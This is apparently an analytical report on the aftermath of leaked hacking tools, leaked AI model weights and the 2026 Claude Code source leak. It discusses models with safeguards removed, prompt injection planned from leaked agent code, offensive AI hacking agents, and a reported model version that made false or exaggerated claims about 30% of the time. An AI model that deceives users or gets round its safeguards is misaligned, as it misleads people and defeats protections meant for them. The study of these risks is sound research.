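The Babuk leak helped some of the ransomware's earlier victims but put other people at risk from new families built on its code. Nobody has published a count of either group. SentinelLABS found ten of these new families, which suggests that attackers gained more overall, because criminals can keep reusing the code, while a recovered key helps only the victims whose files it can decrypt.

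### Leaks that few people could use

The CIA also lost control of its hacking tools. In March 2017, five weeks before the Shadow Brokers released the NSA's Windows exploits, WikiLeaks began publishing thousands of internal CIA documents under the name Vault 7. Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, had leaked them, and in 2024 a US court sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes. Vault 7 received as much attention as the NSA leak, but it led to no outbreak like WannaCry.

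The leaked tools were of little use to attackers, probably mainly because WikiLeaks published descriptions of them and held back most of the working code. Someone who wanted to use a tool would usually have had to write it first, and anyone able to do that had less need of the leak. Defenders could use the descriptions immediately. Cisco studied the documents, found a flaw in more than 300 of its products and fixed it. Symantec used the documents to connect the tools to earlier attacks on 40 targets in 16 countries.

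Hive was an exception, because WikiLeaks published its source code in November 2017. Hive controls programs that an intruder has planted on other people's machines and disguises their messages as ordinary web traffic. In October 2022, almost five years after the release, the Chinese company Qihoo 360 caught a modified version. Its operators had broken in through a flaw in network equipment made by F5 and used a forged security certificate in Kaspersky's name. At first, no antivirus product on VirusTotal recognised the program. Qihoo 360's researchers thought another group had adapted the published code and that the CIA was unlikely to be responsible.

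Mirai's source code spread much faster than Hive's, probably because it worked almost unchanged, found new victims automatically and made money for its operators. Hive's users needed a separate way into each machine, disguised servers to receive the messages, and a reason to watch someone for a long time. Spies have such a reason, but few criminals do. Because spies also try not to get caught, Hive may have had more users than the one group researchers noticed.

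Even working code can be hard to keep in use. The leaked copy of DarkSword contained leftovers from iOS 17 and signs of hurried changes. Pazukhin and Avraham think a new protection in iOS 18.4 had already made some of the kit's older exploits useless. They estimate its developer had to buy and maintain hundreds of devices and automate testing on them, a setup few people who download the kit will have.

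### Arrests and better tools

Arrests work best when a tool depends on the people who run it. The biggest DDoS attacks became rarer after police disrupted the Aisuru botnet, but the Mozi botnet kept running without its operators. Punishing a leaker doesn't recover the tool. By the time Schulte was sentenced, almost seven years after WikiLeaks began publishing the files he leaked, copies were all over the internet. Long prison sentences may still discourage other insiders.

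Leaked tools also compete with everything else that attackers can get. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing a company's defences, was popular for years with criminals, who used pirated copies. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, it turned up in more than a quarter of the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, investigated in 2021. By 2025 the figure was 2%.

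Security companies had spent years learning to recognise Cobalt Strike, police took down hundreds of servers running unlicensed copies in 2024, and criminals had other tools to choose from. All three probably contributed to the fall, though Mandiant's numbers don't show what caused it. The case shows that a very popular tool can almost disappear from serious break-ins within four years, even though its code still works. A stolen AI model can similarly lose its value once anyone can download a better one.

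### AI and the value of a single exploit

Attackers now often act before a patch exists. Help Net Security reports Google's estimates that the first attack came, on average, 63 days after the patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and seven days before it in 2025. Qualys had complete timelines for 52 exploited flaws, and attackers had used 26 of them before they were public. Qualys acknowledges that prominent flaws are probably overrepresented in this group.

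An average below zero mainly reflects zero-days, which attackers use when there is no patch to study, so these figures don't show that AI caused this change. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's investigations, reports that attackers used AI to speed up parts of their work in 2025, but that the vast majority of successful break-ins still came from ordinary human and system failures (Kutscher, 2026).

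Experiments show that AI can produce working exploits for many flaws once they are public. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), Ullah and colleagues gave a team of AI agents the public records of 841 flaws. The agents rebuilt the vulnerable software and produced working exploits for 428 of them, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. The human developers in Ablon and Bogart's study took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. The developers' task was harder because they needed exploits reliable enough for real operations, while the agents only had to show that each flaw could be exploited. But AI models have become much better at this work since 2025.

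The patching formula shows why faster exploit writing makes a leaked exploit less valuable. Suppose someone with a leaked exploit can attack on the day the patch comes out, when all 1,000,000 machines in the illustration are vulnerable. If a rival needs 22 days to write an exploit, about 798,000 machines are still vulnerable when the rival finishes, so the leak lets its holder attack roughly 202,000 more. If AI lets the rival finish in one day, about 990,000 are still vulnerable, and the leak adds only about 10,000.

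This calculation applies only to flaws that already have a patch. A leaked zero-day keeps its full value until the software's maker fixes the flaw, because rivals have no patch to study. A complete iPhone exploit kit is also harder to replace than a single exploit.

Each leaked exploit is worth less because more attackers can make their own soon after every patch, whether or not anything has leaked. This drop in value therefore does not make anyone safer. AI may also extend the life of some leaked tools. If it can adapt a kit like DarkSword to new phones, people who could not have maintained the kit themselves can keep using it.

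## What happened to leaked model weights

Leaked exploits lose most of their value once users install a patch. Leaked AI models have so far lost value mainly because equally good or better models soon became free to download. Three cases are well documented: NovelAI's image generator, Meta's language model LLaMA, and a language model from the French company Mistral that became known as Miqu.

| Model | Posted | How it got out | Owner's response | What the owner released later |
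|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's anime image model | 6 October 2022 | Hackers attacked a company server | Takedown notices | Weights of its oldest anime model, August 2024 |
| LLaMA | 3 March 2023 | Someone shared files meant for approved researchers | Takedown requests, but no change of policy | Llama 2, July 2023 |
| Miqu | About 28 January 2024 | A customer's employee posted it | A joking request for credit | Mixtral 8x22B, a different model, April 2024 |

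### NovelAI's image model

NovelAI started as a service for AI-written stories and added an image generator on 3 October 2022. Its staff had made the generator by further training Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download, on anime pictures. Three days after the launch, hackers released the new model and its training code. Anyone with the leaked files could then make images at home without paying for a subscription, which cost $10 to $25 a month.

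The files spread quickly on Chinese social media, along with tutorials, because few people in China could use foreign AI services. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, used the leak to measure how such a model affects a market. They collected data on 197,068 orders placed with freelance artists on the Chinese platform Mihuashi between January 2022 and February 2023. They compared full-length drawings of anime characters, which the leaked model could produce, with wallpapers, which they thought it could not do well. Any gap in prices or orders that opened between the two categories after the leak can be attributed to it, provided they would otherwise have moved in parallel.

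The paper reports that the price of character drawings fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These figures can't all be right, because 2.21 times as many orders at 36% of the old price would bring in about a fifth less money. The error seems to come from reading changes in logarithms as percentages. When converted correctly, the paper's estimates are a price fall of about 47%, more than three times as many orders, and about 76% more revenue.

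Artists who had joined the platform before the leak still won 97% of the orders, and most of the growth came from cheap drawings for personal use. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model helped artists more than it replaced them. But they compared anime drawings with only one other kind, so anything else that changed the market for anime drawings that winter would look like an effect of the leak. Other free anime models, such as Waifu Diffusion, were in use around that time.

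NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, tried to get the files removed. In one takedown notice to GitHub, it complained that it had caught the same user distributing its model and code for the second time.

Hobbyists also merged the leaked model with others, combining the weights of several models into a new one. In a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user who wanted to avoid the leaked model asked whether another model contained it. The maker answered that it might, through a merge, but that they had forgotten which models they had merged. After a few merges, an owner who wants to enforce its rights can't tell which files to object to.

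NovelAI published an early anime model itself in August 2024, according to the file history of *nai-anime-v1-full*. The company describes the model as its oldest and allows research and personal use. By then it had a much newer product, which *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) describes as built on a larger successor to Stable Diffusion. The old model was probably no longer worth protecting 22 months after the leak.

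### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the learned numbers). Meta gave the weights to researchers case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. Torrent users download pieces of a file from each other, so there is no central copy for the owner to remove. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

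Meta did not deny the leak. It said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but that it still thought its way of sharing the model struck the right balance. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta filed takedown requests and one user's copy went offline. Fortune (2023) reports that the company had no plans to give up its open research practices.

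Hobbyists had the smallest model running on very cheap machines within days. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, recorded the steps between 11 and 14 March:

| Date in 2023 | Days since the torrent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 0 | Someone posts the torrent |
| 11 March | 8 | The smallest LLaMA runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, at ten seconds per token |
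| 12 March | 9 | A programmer releases a simple installer for home computers |
| 13 March | 10 | The model runs on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token; Stanford researchers release Alpaca |
| 14 March | 11 | It runs on an older Pixel 5 at one second per token |
| 18 July | 137 | Meta releases Llama 2 |

The hobbyists did this with quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model takes up less memory. It shrank the smallest LLaMA model from about 13.5 gigabytes to 4. The model loses some quality, though Willison had seen no good measurement of how much.

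Alpaca was a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. LLaMA itself could only continue a text, so a user who wanted an answer had to write the beginning of one. A Stanford team fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. The team spent $500 generating the examples with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and less than $100 on three hours of computing. In the first tests, Alpaca behaved much like text-davinci-003. It was also a case of distillation, because it had learned from that model's answers. OpenAI's terms forbade using its service to build competing models.

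The leak probably played no part in Alpaca's development. Meta had invited academic researchers to apply for the weights, and the Stanford team kept to the research licence. But the team published its 52,000 training examples, so anyone with a leaked copy could try the same fine-tuning. It is less clear whether the programs that ran LLaMA on phones depended on the leak. An approved researcher could have written them, but most hobbyists would not have qualified for access, so most early users probably got the weights from the leak.

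### Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Its instructions for use matched those of Mistral's models, which led people to suspect it came from Mistral. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the model equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model at the time, in most early tests by users. On one test, only GPT-4 scored higher.

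Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked the model. It was an old one that Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised and carried a watermark, a hidden identifying mark. The watermark may have helped Mistral work out which customer was responsible, although Mensch didn't say so.

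Mensch left a comment under the files suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but didn't ask for them to be taken down. According to VentureBeat, somebody had already converted the model back to an unquantised format, and a machine learning scientist expected fine-tuned versions to follow. Mensch could joke about the leak because the company had, he said, made good progress since training the model. Mistral released another open-weight model, Mixtral 8x22B, that April.

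### The forecasts of 2023

The LLaMA leak led to immediate warnings. The Verge article *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* quotes the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who told people to get ready for "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, feared that the more widely such models spread, the more likely someone was to discover a truly dangerous ability in one.

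Three months later, two US senators wrote to Meta about spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Their letter, which Senator Josh Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), says that LLaMA would write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while ChatGPT would refuse. The letter names few real uses of LLaMA and cites no case of fraud involving it. It reports that people had used LLaMA to create profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and that Stanford had taken its Alpaca chatbot offline because of wrong and troubling answers.

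Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that criminal use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images was well documented, but that systematic data on its frequency and harm was still limited. Ladish was therefore right about the kind of misuse, but there isn't enough data to tell whether it amounts to a flood.

There is also little reason to attribute much of it to LLaMA. In March 2023 the leaked model was awkward for scammers to use because it had not been trained to follow instructions. They could also try ChatGPT, which people had already misused for phishing and malware, as the senators pointed out. Without a dated first case of fraud or another attack, we cannot calculate LLaMA's time to first use as we can for EternalBlue or DarkSword.

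### Why the effect of a leak is hard to isolate

Even a sharp rise in AI-written scams during 2023 would not be clear evidence of the leak's effect, because from 18 July anyone could legally download Llama 2, a better model, and most businesses could use it commercially. The leak therefore gave the general public a head start of about four and a half months. It might also have influenced Meta's decision to release Llama 2, but the company was already inclined to release its models openly. The senators' letter notes that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. According to VentureBeat, Mark Zuckerberg told staff after the letter that Meta remained committed to open science.

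The gap between leak and public release was even shorter for Stable Diffusion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* lists a reported leak of the model on 4chan in mid-August 2022, shortly before its planned public release, and describes users making pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. Without the leak, the same people could have started within days by using the public release.

NovelAI's model and Miqu also depended on open releases, because their makers had started from Stable Diffusion and Llama 2. Another company with the right data and enough money could have trained similar models from the same starting points. The leaks saved others only the cost of that extra training, which was presumably much smaller than the cost of training a leading model from scratch.

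NovelAI's case comes closest to isolating the effect of a leak, because drawings can be compared with wallpapers. But Stable Diffusion had been free for more than a month when the NovelAI model leaked, and could also have caused the effect. Zhang and colleagues respond that Chinese searches for AI painting were negligible until October, which suggests that the leak, or the attention it attracted, made a difference.

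### Altered versions of released models

Open releases are a better guide to what people do with weights than these three leaks, because there are far more of them and researchers can study the results openly. Most of what people do with weights is ordinary. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned versions made up 21% of model downloads on Hugging Face, versions with further general training another 16%, and quantised versions 4%.

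Removing a model's safeguards takes few resources, however, and many people do it. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It found 3,471 such models and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. These totals are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results in a single pass and nobody measured its error rate.

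At least 1,055 accounts produced altered models, and 61% of them published only one. Copying was much more concentrated: three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The producers and copiers were mostly different people and showed no sign of coordinating. Copiers used whatever models were public, and some took requests from users. Others made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models.

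Takedowns against the original producers are ineffective because other accounts already hold copies. 10a Labs suggests that action against the few large copiers would be more effective. Hugging Face no longer hosts the account of one of the three, which held 936 copies. According to the report, those models persist elsewhere, but it doesn't include a count. Compressing a model takes little skill, so new copiers could probably replace the old ones if enough people wanted the files.

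Production is also speeding up. Until November 2025, about 89 newly altered models appeared each month. The work then became easier, and the average rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The alterations don't always work fully. A 2025 study by Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs, catalogued 8,608 altered models and found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests in refusal tests.

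### Who uses them

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for models without safeguards by mapping how 17,104 language models on Hugging Face descended from each other and which data their makers had used. A program then inferred from these connections that 11,598 of the models lacked safeguards. The team tested a random sample of 84 of these and found that all lacked safeguards, though a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3.5%.

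Twenty-five of these models had more than a million downloads each. These downloads don't reliably measure demand for models that will help with anything, because some of the models never had safeguards. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that Mistral released without safeguards and that developers use as a starting point for many kinds of products. The count of 11,598 also includes such models, so it is not comparable with 10a Labs' 3,471.

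Lin and colleagues examined 188 web applications from seven directories of AI tools and found 52 that ran on models without safeguards. These offered erotic role-play, unrestricted chat, help with hacking and malicious code. One of them, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

On three underground forums, the team found 32 listings related to such models. Experienced users gave newcomers detailed help building their own substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots sold to criminals. The number of listings is small, but forum posts don't show how many people followed the advice, and criminals can also talk in more private places.

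10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards, and classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious. It classified the other 1,232 as ambiguous because people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes. The applications included 257 cybersecurity tools and nine dedicated malware generators. They had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) in total, or about seven each. Most of them probably have very few users, and these figures don't show that anyone used the applications to attack a victim.

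The evidence of harm is stronger for images. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied 4chan users who make fake nude pictures of real people. Among the generated scenes that the study breaks down by model, Stable Diffusion and its larger successor, SDXL, accounted for 42.4%, and Flux for 15.3%. Wan, a video model, accounted for 66.5% of the videos. Anyone can download all the main models, fine-tune them and run them without a safety filter. Their developers released them deliberately, but a leaked image model of similar quality would have been just as useful for making these pictures.

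### What a stronger model's leak might look like

A leaked model that was clearly better than anything free would probably attract the people who already alter and copy models, since they tend to work on whatever is good and available. In early 2024, 1% of the new files in 10a Labs' collection were based on Chinese models. By the second quarter of 2025 the share was 55%, mainly because of Alibaba's Qwen models, and it has since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes the shift to Qwen's wide availability, since the people who copy models treat Chinese and Western ones alike.

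Such a leak would also remove more protection than an open release does. The owner of a closed model can filter requests and close suspicious accounts, but neither measure affects someone running a stolen copy. The only remaining protection is the model's training, which others can undo. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions evidence that leaving harmful topics out of the original training data works better, but describes technical protections for open-weight models as immature overall. A company that never expects to publish its weights may have less reason to use that method.

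Hardware would limit how many people could use a leading closed model if it leaked. About 41% of the files that 10a Labs counted were models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a laptop or a home graphics card. The leading closed models are almost certainly far larger. Quantisation would reduce the hardware needed, as it did with LLaMA, but a hobbyist still couldn't run one on a phone. Criminal gangs and governments could rent or buy enough computers, and running costs as low as RAND estimated would not deter them.

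People without the hardware could pay someone else to run the model. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a version of a Mistral model with its safeguards removed and charges 20 cents per million tokens of input. A business that openly offered stolen weights would risk being sued, so it would more likely operate from a country where the model's owner has little legal power, or sell only to criminals. This suggests that a leaked frontier model would at first have far fewer users than LLaMA did, but a larger share of them would have substantial resources. How long the model stayed attractive would depend on how quickly free models caught up.

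### Theft of leading models' weights

Hackers took NovelAI's model, which generates only anime images, from the company's server. Bengio and colleagues seem to overlook this case when they report no publicly confirmed weight thefts as of December 2025, perhaps because their report covers only general-purpose AI.

In a prominent accusation in 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese firms had used large networks of accounts to extract abilities from Claude, in breach of the company's terms. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, uses the term "model theft" for distillation, which gives the copier some of Claude's skills but not the model itself.

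The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no one has stolen a leading model. The public learned only in 2021 that APT31 had been using a copied NSA exploit since about 2015, and a government that stole weights would be just as keen to keep it secret. Stolen weights would also be harder to detect, because a thief can run the model entirely on private computers, while an exploit has to run on a victim's device, where a company such as Lockheed Martin or Kaspersky may find it. Unless the owner notices the copying or someone involved talks, a theft could remain secret for as long as the model is useful.

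## What happened when the code of an AI agent leaked

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its agent for writing software. The weights of the Claude models the agent uses did not leak. Anyone who copied the code had a leading company's scaffold but still needed a model, so the case gives some idea of how useful a scaffold is on its own.

### What the scaffold contains

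A language model only produces text. For it to fix a bug, other software has to open the files, run the tests, send the model the results and prompt it for the next step. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven such programs, which they call harnesses. They divide a harness into seven parts: the loop that alternates between prompting the model and carrying out its answer, the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the safety controls, the management of helper agents, and the means for users to add features. The simplest harnesses leave out the helper agents.

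Claude Code is one of the larger examples, with 43 tools for jobs such as reading files and running commands. According to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, each tool has its own permission check between the model and the user's computer. The agent always keeps a short index of its memories in view and opens the longer notes only when it needs them. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, the scaffold replaces the older parts with a summary. The model still chooses which file to open.

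The number of lines in a scaffold is a poor measure of its value. Mini-SWE-agent, a research program of about 100 lines, reportedly solves over 74% of the problems in a standard test of bug fixing, compared with a reported 72.7% for Claude Code. The makers measured these scores themselves, using different models, so the scores don't show which program is better. But Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the extra code in commercial products serves other purposes, such as safety and ease of use.

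### How the code got out

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry where programmers download software. The published code is normally compressed and hard to read. But version 2.1.88 included a 59.8-megabyte source map, a debugging file that translates the compressed code back into the original. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* explains that Anthropic's build software creates source maps by default, and that the list of files to leave out of the package didn't mention them. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) points out that the usual security scanners did not check for this kind of mistake, because they look for flaws and passwords in the code itself.

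The source map exposed about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files. Accounts differ on whether it contained all the code or pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, but anyone could get the code either way. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed the leak and announced it on X.

Anthropic called the leak human error in packaging and said it had exposed no customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the release process included a few manual steps and the team had done one incorrectly. A similar mistake had exposed an early version of the program in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). Days before the second leak, Anthropic had also left close to 3,000 internal files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model.

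### Counting the copies

Copies appeared on GitHub within hours. Anthropic withdrew the faulty version and sent GitHub a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law. A website that follows the law's procedure is not liable for what its users upload. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains that the website must remove material when a copyright owner reports it, and that users can send a counter-notice if they think the removal was a mistake.

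The takedown affected thousands of projects that contained no leaked code, because of how GitHub handles forks. A fork is a user's own copy of a project, and GitHub keeps it linked to the original. In *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub said copyright owners would have to report each fork separately, since forks can differ greatly from the original. But GitHub makes an exception for networks of more than 100 linked projects if the owner alleges that all or most of the forks infringe to the same extent.

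Anthropic had sent GitHub takedown notices before. GitHub (2025) processed one, dated 10 March 2025, against 15 repositories after Anthropic had identified all the known forks. It processed another notice of the same date against a whole network of 438 repositories, under the exception for large networks.

In 2026 the exception covered about 8,100 repositories. The copy Anthropic reported was in the same network as its own public Claude Code project, which users were free to fork. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes a developer who received a takedown notice although his fork contained only skills, examples and documentation from the public project. Cherny said this was unintentional. Anthropic then withdrew the notice for everything except one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which relays a PCMag report. The company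 told TechCrunch that GitHub had restored the other forks, in a statement quoted by Analytics Insight.

These events explain most of the conflicting counts. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026), reported more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations", but many of those repositories held nothing from the leak. Others reported 8,100 notices, but GitHub had applied a single notice to 8,100 repositories. The 97 repositories in the narrowed notice are the best-documented copies. That number is a minimum because it excludes files that people re-uploaded, posted on other sites or kept on their own computers.

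Two much higher figures are harder to explain. *Inside Claude Code* gives more than 40,000 forks, and the website Live in the Future gives 82,000. Neither explains how the forks were counted, and both figures are far larger than the size of the whole network that GitHub disabled. They may include forks of a rewritten version that soon became more popular than the leaked code.

### Rewriting the code with AI

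While Anthropic was pursuing direct copies, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's rival agent Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language, Python. The rewrite took one night, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026), an analysis for the intellectual property blog IPKat. The result, Claw Code, received about 100,000 stars on GitHub within days, and a Rust version followed. The Wall Street Journal reported that the programmer behind a popular rewrite, presumably this one, wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown.

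Software companies have long been able to imitate a competitor's program legally through clean-room design. One team studies the original and describes what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from that description. Claw Code's makers also call their project a clean-room effort. Jenkins notes that no court has yet applied the idea to AI, and cites the objection that in such a rewrite "the separation is architectural, not cognitive". The steps may be separate, but that is different from separating two groups of people who know different things.

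To decide whether Claw Code infringes Anthropic's copyright, a court would first have to decide whether Anthropic holds a copyright in Claude Code. Claude Code reportedly wrote around 90% of its own code. A US appeals court has ruled that works an AI creates entirely on its own cannot be copyrighted, and the US Copyright Office refuses protection where the system, rather than a person, determined the creative elements. Anthropic could answer that its programmers directed the work and used Claude as a tool, but the law has not settled how much human direction copyright requires.

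If Anthropic does own the copyright, Claw Code's makers might plead fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court let Google copy parts of a programming interface so that developers could apply their existing skills to a new platform. Jenkins doubts that this ruling helps Claw Code much, because the rewrite might be too close to an adaptation of the original and might draw subscribers away from Anthropic. She thinks the rewrite probably lacks the originality of an independent work.

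Claw Code was still online when Jenkins wrote on 30 April, and Barbaste and colleagues listed it among the active projects in July. Anthropic may have decided that a lawsuit was too risky, since losing could establish that its own AI-written code has no protection. This is a guess, and the company may have thought the matter too minor to sue over.

Takedowns were already a weak way to contain a leak, as NovelAI found when hobbyists merged its model with others. AI makes them even weaker for source code. One person can now do in a night a rewrite that would once have taken a team of programmers many weeks, and the owner then has to win a legal argument before it can rely on a takedown notice. The notices did make direct copies harder to find. Jin also rewrote only the core of the program, so the new version may lack some of the detail in the original 512,000 lines, but a rival looking for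 ideas would mostly want the core.

A broad takedown also harms legitimate users. In 2025, GitHub processed 2,661 takedown notices that affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice. An owner has good reason to report a whole network of forks, because the code keeps spreading while they check each one.

### What rivals learned

Nolan's article warned that a competitor could use the code to work out how Claude Code operates and improve its own products. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) called it "a free engineering education", but noted that outsiders had already reverse-engineered Claude Code. According to Axios, the new information was mainly about Anthropic's plans. The code contained dozens of switched-off features that looked finished, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away and a process that reviews past sessions for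 lessons.

The files also mentioned unreleased models. According to *Inside Claude Code*, they recorded that one version of a model called Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, up from 16.7% in an earlier version. Competitors could use this to learn what Anthropic was having trouble with. Such information loses its value quickly, because a plan stops being secret once the product comes out.

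Trend Micro found that the leaked code included a mechanism for adding fake tool descriptions to Claude Code's traffic, to spoil the data for competitors who wanted to train their own models on it. A competitor who knows what the fake descriptions look like can try to filter them out. There is no public evidence that anyone did, but this part of the code was probably more useful to someone distilling Claude than the designs for memory and tools.

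Those designs were less exclusive than the excitement suggested. Anyone could already read the source code of three direct competitors to Claude Code, because OpenAI, Google and Mistral were developing their coding agents in the open. OpenCode, an independent open-source agent that works with many companies' models, had about 184,000 stars by July, far more than Claw Code.

Rival products did become more like Claude Code that spring. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions from April and July 2026 and found that Codex had adopted the exact names of Claude Code's hooks, the points at which users can attach their own commands. Codex could also import a user's Claude Code sessions and settings. Users work with these features directly, so OpenAI could have copied them without the leak. It also had a commercial reason to copy them, since familiar names and an import function make it easier for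 Anthropic's customers to switch.

Academic researchers used the leaked code. Barbaste and colleagues relied on a circulating copy for their comparison, whereas an earlier study of thirteen agents had left out Claude Code because its source was not public. By July, Anthropic had moved on to version 2.1.206, and Barbaste and colleagues warn that the current program may differ from the one they studied.

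### Flaws in Claude Code

Source code makes it easier to look for vulnerabilities. Trend Micro warned that attackers could use the leaked files to find flaws and plan prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an agent reads. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Fortune that details of Anthropic's internal systems might help sophisticated attackers get around its safeguards.

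Researchers have found serious flaws in Claude Code, but the documented ones don't show that the leak helped anyone find them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that let a malicious project steal a user's data, including the keys to their Anthropic account, before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65, which predates the leaked version, so whoever found it didn't use the leaked code.

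Later in 2026, Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays hackers to demonstrate new vulnerabilities, included coding agents among its targets for the first time. One contestant broke into Codex with a single bug and won $40,000, and two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts against Claude Code and Codex succeeded only by using flaws the makers already knew about. Codex is open source and Cursor is closed, so contestants could evidently break into agents with or without the source code. The published results don't show whether anyone had studied the leaked files.

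If someone finds a flaw through the leaked code, Anthropic can fix the official program and send its users an update. Copies of the old code stay vulnerable, but that mainly affects the people who run them.

### Malware disguised as the leak

Criminals were the quickest to profit from the leak, without using the code itself. By 1 April, within 24 hours of the leak, they had set up GitHub pages that offered "leaked" copies of Claude Code with extra features unlocked. Some of the pages appeared near the top of Google's results. The download installed one program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and another that turns the victim's computer into a proxy for the criminals' traffic.

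The operators could move this fast because they only had to change the brand they imitated. Trend Micro traced the pages to a campaign that had been running since at least February and had imitated more than 25 brands, including AI tools, trading software and a video downloader. Every version delivered the same malware. When GitHub removed an account, the operators opened another.

We know much less about whether the campaign succeeded than about how fast it moved. Trend Micro searched for repositories with related names created in the week after the leak. It found 104 and confirmed that two of them distributed malware, but it doesn't say how many victims there were. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it may have a reason to exaggerate them, but its count here makes the problem look small.

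The people behind the fake downloads needed only the news of the leak, so the 24 hours are not a time to first use like those for EternalBlue and DarkSword, where attackers used the leaked exploits themselves. Any famous leak could have worked equally well, even one whose contents were useless. The people most at risk were those looking for the stolen files, who expected to download unofficial software from a stranger and had little chance of checking it.

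### Did the code make attackers more capable?

A limited search of news reports and research papers from the following months found no case in which the leaked code made an attacker or a rival agent more capable. This is fairly weak evidence of no effect, because a company that borrowed a technique would be unlikely to announce it, and criminals rarely publish their tools. Models also improved a lot during 2026, which would hide a small gain from a better scaffold.

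Still, a large effect would be surprising. An attacker who wanted a scaffold could already choose among several free ones, and some developers had published agents designed to break into computers. These agents are meant for security testers, but criminals can use them too, as they already use Metasploit.

HexStrike AI, which appeared on GitHub in 2025, connects a language model to more than 150 existing security tools. In September 2025, Check Point described underground forum posts about using it against flaws in Citrix network equipment that Citrix had disclosed days earlier. Some posters claimed to have succeeded, and some offered vulnerable systems for sale. The posts show that criminals were interested almost immediately, but they are weaker evidence that the tool worked. People selling access have a reason to exaggerate, and a forum post can't show how much of an attack the AI carried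 out.

The evidence on Villager, an agent from a Chinese group called Cyberspike, is thinner. The security company Straiker reported in the same month that people had downloaded it about 10,000 times in two months. Straiker feared that it would become as popular with criminals as Cobalt Strike had been. But the count may include downloads by testers, curious programmers and automated systems, so it shows only that the agent was easy to get.

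Both agents suit an attacker better than Claude Code does. Their makers released them deliberately, already connected to attack tools, while Claude Code is built for programming and includes permission checks that an attacker would want to remove. The leak may have taught attackers something about managing memory or coordinating helper agents, but they would have had to build the rest themselves or take it from a project that was already free.

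## How much of an AI's hacking ability lies in the scaffold

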